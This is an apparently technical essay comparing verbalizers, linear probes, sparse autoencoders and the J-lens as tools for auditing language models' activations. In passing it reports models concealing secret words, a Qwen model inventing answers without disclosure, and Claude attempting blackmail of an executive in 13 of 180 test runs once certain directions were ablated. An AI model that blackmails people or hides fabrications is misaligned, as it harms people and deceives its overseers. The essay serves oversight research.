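If networks do not converge on a shared pattern, vec2vec should fail, because it relies on that pattern alone. UAV is less vulnerable because its adapters learn from matched activations and text, so they can connect two models that arrange their concepts quite differently. UAV's success is therefore not strong evidence of convergence.

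But the decoder needs to have the donor model's concepts. Suppose the donor was trained on thousands of games of a new board game and represents a kind of trap that has no name in English. A decoder that knows only chess might describe the trap as a fork, or leave it out and write about board games in general. Either description would read well. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* reports fluent answers unrelated to the input, and confusion between similar entities, even on ordinary texts.

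Those tests can't show how often missing concepts cause such errors, because Wikipedia, news and tweets contain little that one modern language model knows and another doesn't. UAV's answers get topics right more often than details. This needn't mean that different models' representations match only roughly, because the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 has the same weakness even though its verbalizer is a copy of the model it describes. A better test would teach a donor something new, as Li and colleagues did with their invented biographies, and check whether a decoder without that training could describe it.

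A decoder can also be useful because it lacks information that the target has. In the auditing game, the NLA's verbalizer began as a copy of the target, so it may already have contained information about the invented paper. If a separate decoder with no previous exposure to the paper described its contents correctly and in detail, the information would almost certainly have come from the target's activations.

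## What text loses compared with the raw vectors

Even a verbalizer that shared every concept with its target model couldn't put more information about a passage into its text than the activation contains, if the activation is all it receives. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory. Let $Y$ be a property of the passage, such as its language, $H$ the activation and $Z$ the description. The mutual information $I(Y;H)$ is the number of bits by which knowing the activation reduces our uncertainty about the property, on average. Then

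$$I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;H)$$

The verbalizer wrote the description from the activation alone, so the description adds no information about the passage once the activation is known. The activation and the description together therefore contain exactly $I(Y;H)$ bits about the property, and the description alone can't contain more than that.

A verbalizer can add general knowledge, such as the currency of a country it recognises, but this doesn't raise the limit.

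Text can still make information easier to use. Suppose an activation has two numbers, each 1 or −1, and a passage is formal if they match and informal if they differ. No straight line separates the formal points from the informal ones, so a linear probe can classify at most three of the four possible points correctly. A verbalizer, which is a large nonlinear network, could write "formal" or "informal" correctly for all four. The text would no longer distinguish [1, 1] from [−1, −1], but someone who only cared about formality would do better with the text than with the probe.

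### Probes against descriptions

Chalnev made this comparison for six yes-or-no questions, using his verbalizer for Qwen3-8B. For each question he trained a linear probe on labelled activations, and had GPT-5 answer the same question from the verbalizer's description. He tried both the activation at the last token and the average over all tokens. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Question about | Probe, last token | Text, last token | Probe, average | Text, average |
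|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 88.5 | 72.5 | 87.0 | 79.5 |
| Gender in a biography | 81.0 | 61.3 | 96.2 | 70.8 |
| Sports news | 94.2 | 91.5 | 98.8 | 97.8 |
| Tense | 97.5 | 94.5 | 98.5 | 91.2 |
| Singular or plural | 96.2 | 88.5 | 96.7 | 63.4 |
| Language | 99.5 | 50.7 | 99.2 | 54.8 |

The probe scored higher every time, though only by a point on averaged activations for sports news. It had an advantage because it was trained on the question used in the test. The verbalizer wrote its description without being given the question, so a description of a film review might well use its limited length on the plot.

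Some of the loss comes from how Chalnev trained the verbalizer. It was near chance at identifying the language of a text because it had trained only on English, and a version trained on several languages scored 78.5% and 85.5%. English can name other languages, such as French, so writing the descriptions in English didn't prevent them from being correct.

An arithmetic test shows the same thing more clearly. The target model read problems such as "4 * 7 = ", and Chalnev took the activation just before the answer. For two-digit answers, a probe identified the first digit every time, so the activation clearly contained it. The verbalizer's descriptions included that digit for 52% of the problems and the full answer for none, and they mostly repeated a few numbers such as 5 and 10 whatever the problem was.

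The data-processing inequality also applies to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), since the encoder computes its features from the activation. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that linear probes were almost perfect at a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, even on kinds of prompt absent from their training data. Classifiers that used only SAE features did worse on these unfamiliar prompts, and training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. But the task suited probes, because the researchers already knew what they wanted to detect.

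### How much of the input a layer keeps

The vectors can contain far more information about the input than any of these descriptions. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) tried to recover the full text of 64 web passages, each cut to at most 256 tokens, from the vectors in one layer of a language model. They gave every possible token at every position a score and adjusted the scores by gradient descent until the resulting input produced vectors close to the target ones.

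They also added random noise to the vectors first, to find out how much damage the information could survive. They measured the damage by correlation distance, which is 0 if the noisy vector has the same pattern as the original and 1 if the two are unrelated. For noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the distance is about

$$1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/\mathrm{Var}(h)}}$$

A distance of 0.7 means that the noise has about ten times the variance of the vector. In the lower layers of BERT and OPT-350m, two small and fairly old models, recovery was still nearly perfect at that distance. Recovery from deeper layers was more sensitive to noise. For one passage, 6% of the tokens recovered from the middle of BERT were wrong at a distance of 0.4, and all of them were wrong at 0.8. Recovery from GPT-2 was much less accurate, but well above chance.

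This robustness comes from redundancy, since each piece of information affects many numbers and survives if noise changes them all a little. A short description has much less redundancy, so if a verbalizer writes "Sarah" for "Alice", a reader may be unable to recover the right name from the rest of the text.

However, Onoo and colleagues apparently matched the vectors at all of a passage's positions together, while a verbalizer usually receives only one vector. A single vector presumably contains much less of a long passage, so their result doesn't establish that a better verbalizer could have quoted the passage. It also doesn't establish that the model uses everything the search recovered.

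### The part of its state that a model can report

The J-lens, which ranks the tokens that an activation makes a model more likely to write, comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026). Gurnee and colleagues used it, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, to find which part of a model's state the model can put into words. The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction in activation space. The researchers approximate an activation as a sum of a few of these directions with positive weights, and call that sum the activation's J-space component.

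This component is small. In the middle layers, about 25 token directions are typically active at once, and together they account for at most 10% of the activations' variance.

The J-space component, though small, has a large effect on what Claude reports. In one experiment, Claude had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers built a vector for each item from Claude's activations when it was asked about that item, and split the vector into its J-space component, which held 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. They then swapped one item for another using only one of the two parts, scaled to the same size. The new item was among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials with the J-space component and in 5% with the rest. When the researchers swapped the rest while holding the J-space component fixed, the new item was never among the top five.

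The same was largely true of reasoning that Claude doesn't write down. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude first has to identify the animal as a spider, and replacing "spider" with "ant" in its activations changes its answer from 8 to 6. Over 90 prompts with this kind of unstated step, swapping the J-space component produced the intended new answer 61% of the time. Swapping the rest did so 28% of the time, but only 6% while holding the J-space component fixed.

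Other tasks bypass this component. When Claude read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in J-space, Claude said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence. Claude can also break lines at the right width without any number appearing in the J-lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed Claude's answer.

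A list of J-lens tokens would therefore omit the line length in the first case, although Claude was using it. "The line is 43 characters long" is an ordinary English sentence, so a separate verbalizer could in principle learn to write it whether or not Claude was ready to report the number. Gurnee and colleagues measured something closer to what a model is ready to report than to what English can express. The 10% is also an imperfect estimate, because the J-lens has no directions for concepts without a single-token name.

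If the part of an activation that drives reports and unwritten reasoning has at most a tenth of the variance, an autoencoder could lose all of it and still have a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of about 0.9. That part can also matter for safety. In the test where Claude has an opportunity to blackmail an executive, the researchers removed J-space directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". Claude then attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before the removal.

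The part of the activation outside J-space is probably less interesting to an auditor, since the SAE features there mostly concern syntax and other bookkeeping. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that training might reinforce a misaligned behaviour until it became automatic and bypassed J-space, as line breaking does.

### When the description beats the original text

Models also use some information to predict text but are bad at reporting it. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLA descriptions could make three kinds of such information available: the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. Each can help predict the next word, but developers probably don't train an assistant to state it. The researchers removed any document that revealed the answer.

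Qwen3-8B answered a question about each attribute in 32 different wordings. Sometimes it received the document, and sometimes only NLA descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random positions in the document. For almost every wording, it was more accurate with the descriptions than with the document.

This is consistent with the data-processing inequality. The document contains at least as much information about its author as any description of Qwen's activations, but Qwen answers badly when it has to get that information from the document. Here, the translation makes the information easier to use.

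The source of the improvement is less clear. Perhaps the activations represented the attribute and the verbalizer reported it. But the verbalizer is a copy of Qwen with extra training, including a warm start on summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6. That training may have taught it to make and state inferences that the original Qwen doesn't. Qwen also received eight samples of the description at each position, or 32 to 64 descriptions per document, so occasional good guesses could together have helped it. A useful control would be to train another copy of Qwen to write the same kind of summary directly from the document. If its summaries helped as much, the activations would not be essential to the improvement.

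The advantage may also disappear in stronger models. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when given only the documents, which leaves less room for descriptions to improve accuracy.

A second test concerns information that a model might hide. Bazzani and Mossing wrote 62 office tasks, such as looking up an identifier or checking a status, that Qwen couldn't complete because the information was missing. They kept the cases where Qwen reliably invented the answer without disclosing it. A judge looked in the descriptions for signs that Qwen's activations represented the answer as invented, such as the phrase "mock license records". The judge wrongly flagged about 1% of descriptions from transcripts without an invented answer. The results varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use this test to compare versions of the NLA.

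The third is the test of whether a misleading black square caused Qwen's wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. It had 438 cases where the square caused the mistake and 438 of similar difficulty where Qwen made the same mistake without it. The judge saw 48 labelled descriptions from other cases before estimating whether the square was responsible. The test is stricter than an earlier one by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, in which a description only had to indicate whether the square marked the right answer, because the cause of a mistake depends on what the model would have done without the square and not just on what is in the prompt.

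### Giving the verbalizer more to read

A standard NLA receives one activation from one layer, so some of the information missing from its text may have been elsewhere in the network. For six of the Qwen models that conceal a secret word, the standard NLA named the word more reliably when Bazzani and Mossing gave it an activation from a layer before layer 24, the only layer it had trained on. They therefore trained a version that receives the activations from 28 layers at one position and still reconstructs only layer 24. This version did better than the standard NLA on those secret words and on concepts that the researchers had added at layer 12, and about as well or better on the other tests.

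Next they added information from earlier positions. A learned attention step compares the current activation with each earlier one and turns the similarities into weights $w_s$ that sum to one. The verbalizer then receives, along with the activations from the 28 layers, the vector

$$z(t)=\sum_{s<t} w_s\,W_V\,h_{24}(s)$$

where $h_{24}(s)$ is the layer-24 activation at position $s$ and $W_V$ is a learned matrix. This helped with dating books and made little difference elsewhere. The period of a book presumably shows in many small choices of wording, so it makes sense that a wider view would help.

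A more direct approach is to give the verbalizer the activations at 12 consecutive positions. This also helped with dating books, but the descriptions started to copy the input. On average, they quoted 11.2 tokens in a row, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the input reached an FVE of 0.64, while this NLA reached about 0.8, so much of the NLA's score could have come from quotation. The researchers saw no sign of this problem in their other test scores.

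### Rewarding claims that a judge can check

More input doesn't stop a verbalizer from inventing details. To reduce the false claims, Bazzani and Mossing continued training for 50 steps after the usual 500 and had Claude Opus 4.8 score the descriptions for accuracy. The judge saw the text up to the current position and four continuations that the researchers had sampled. It gave each description a score $s$ from 1 to 9, and the reward increased by

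$$\beta\,\frac{s-5}{4}$$

with $\beta$ chosen so that this term accounted for about half of the variation in reward. Claims that the judge could check became substantially more accurate. The descriptions became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had added to the activations, but the other tests showed no clear loss.

Using this kind of supervision from the start of training made the text vague. In one example, a notice about an awards event mentions Korean language courses and Cornell gift cards. The ordinary NLA gave a specific but wrong description of a student organisation at UC Berkeley that promotes a Korean club at Loyola in Chicago. The NLA with supervision throughout described an "academic event or presentation announcement" related to Korean language or culture.

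Scoring can favor vague text over specific guesses. Suppose a correct specific claim earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and a vague one earns 0. If the verbalizer names the right university 30% of the time, naming one earns an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so writing "a university" scores higher. The judge was instructed to give almost no credit for vague statements, but the incentive remains if wrong statements score even lower. With just 50 steps of supervision, the average rating for vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

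The accuracy reward also doesn't cover the claims that matter most in an audit, because the judge ignored any claim it couldn't check, including claims about the model's inner state. A verbalizer could therefore learn to describe Korean courses correctly and still invent a motive.

### What more training can and cannot recover

An NLA that combined more layers, earlier positions and the accuracy reward beat the ordinary one on most tests. But longer training kept improving reconstruction while lowering some scores, including those for dating books and for identifying the methods behind answers to maths problems. Averaged over twelve training runs, other scores levelled off, and a few kept rising.

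Bazzani and Mossing suggest different reasons for these patterns. As with the misleading square, the activations may contain little more information about the age of bloggers than the descriptions do. Opus 4.8 was worse at judging age from the documents than at judging period or native language. For the maths methods and the period of books, the information is probably in the activations, since the descriptions contained more of it before training crowded it out. Scores for secret words and added concepts rose through most of training, so the verbalizer may just need more training.

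Only the first reason would also limit a probe. A probe trained on the same activation could still detect the period of a book after it had stopped appearing in the verbalizer's output.

### Predicting what would have happened otherwise

Auditors often want to know what caused a behaviour and what would have changed it. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests this with CHIVE, a system of AI agents that finds unexpected behaviours in ordinary use and experiments on them by editing the prompt. In one case, a model misstated the range of a function, and the agents found that renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" affected how often the model made this error.

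The researchers took up to two true claims and two false ones about an edit's effect from each investigation. The paper counts a claim as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. The false claims were plausible because an agent had selected each one as promising enough to test.

Other agents then had to predict the outcomes, and tools for reading activations gave them no advantage over the transcript alone. This result is serious for anyone who wants to explain behaviour with descriptions, because a correct explanation should help with this kind of prediction.

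Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activation contains little of this information to begin with, in which case it needn't have been lost in translation. When a model reads "max" and "min", it has no obvious reason to represent what it would do if the names were "a" and "b". Such facts depend on the model's weights, and the activations come from only one prompt. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. According to their forum post, this ability generalised to settings outside the training data, so at least some of these effects are predictable by other means.

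### One question, fifty thousand tokens

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether Qwen3-8B invents a fact anywhere in a 50,000-token transcript. The model has about 8 billion parameters, and processing each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter. Running it over the transcript therefore takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations, not counting those that compare positions in attention, and produces all the activations.

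A linear probe multiplies each activation's 4,096 numbers by 4,096 weights and adds the results, which is about 8,200 operations per token. A verbalizer of the same size as Qwen that writes 150 tokens about each activation needs 150 × 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations, or 2.4 × 10¹². These rough estimates leave out the cost of training and of reading the verbalizer's prompt:

| Method | Operations for the transcript | Compared with running Qwen |
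|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 4 × 10⁸ | 0.00005% |
| J-lens at one layer | 6 × 10¹³ | 8% |
| Verbalizer, every 64 tokens averaged | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ | 2.3 times |
| Verbalizer, every token | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 150 times |

The verbalizer would write 7.5 million tokens, which a person or another model would then have to read to find the answer. An activation oracle would use less compute because it can answer the question in one word, but with a 20-token prompt it would still use about 20 times as much as running Qwen. A thousand probes, each for a different question, would add only about 0.05% to the compute of running Qwen.

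Averaging activations before describing them, as in the third row, saves a great deal but suits only some questions. Suppose a signal of strength 1 appears at only one of 64 positions, and every position has independent noise of the same strength. Averaging reduces the signal to 1/64 but the noise only to about 1/8, so the signal becomes eight times weaker relative to the noise. If the signal is present at all 64 positions, it stays at 1 and becomes eight times stronger relative to the noise. Bazzani and Mossing found both effects. Secret words appeared mostly at the start of the assistant's turn, and the verbalizer became steadily less likely to name them as more tokens were averaged. For invented facts, averaging helped until the window was longer than the invented text. An NLA they trained partly on averages did better on secret words with wide windows.

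The probe needs labelled examples, which the table leaves out. To train a probe for invented facts, the auditor would first have to collect cases where the model definitely invented something and cases where it didn't. If the examples were all staged office tasks, the probe might detect broken tools instead. Errors add up over a long transcript with either method. A false alarm rate of 1% of positions, the rate for descriptions in the fabrication test, would mean 500 false alarms here. The descriptions would give the auditor text to compare with the transcript, but a plausible false description could make a false alarm more convincing.

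### Which method for which task

When researchers can state a question in advance and label examples for it, a probe is the obvious choice. Probes have been more accurate in the comparisons so far, and they take so little compute that developers can monitor every token a model produces. When there is no fixed question, the J-lens is useful for a first look. It also takes little compute, and it calculates its tokens directly instead of relying on a second language model that might invent things. But the reader has to work out how the tokens relate.

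Free-form descriptions are worth using when nobody knows what to look for, or when the answer takes a full sentence to express. For example, nobody would have trained a probe beforehand for the model's belief that the user was Russian. For this kind of work, an auditor can describe a few hundred well-chosen positions, using a small fraction of the compute needed to describe the full transcript.

An auditor can also use the methods in sequence. If the descriptions at several positions suggest that the model represents its user as Russian, the auditor can collect prompts by Russian and other writers, train a probe on the activations, and run it over millions of tokens. The probe's accuracy on new prompts would also show whether the activations distinguish the two groups, without relying on the verbalizer's descriptions. To find out whether the difference affects the model's output, the auditor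 would still have to change the activations and rerun the model.
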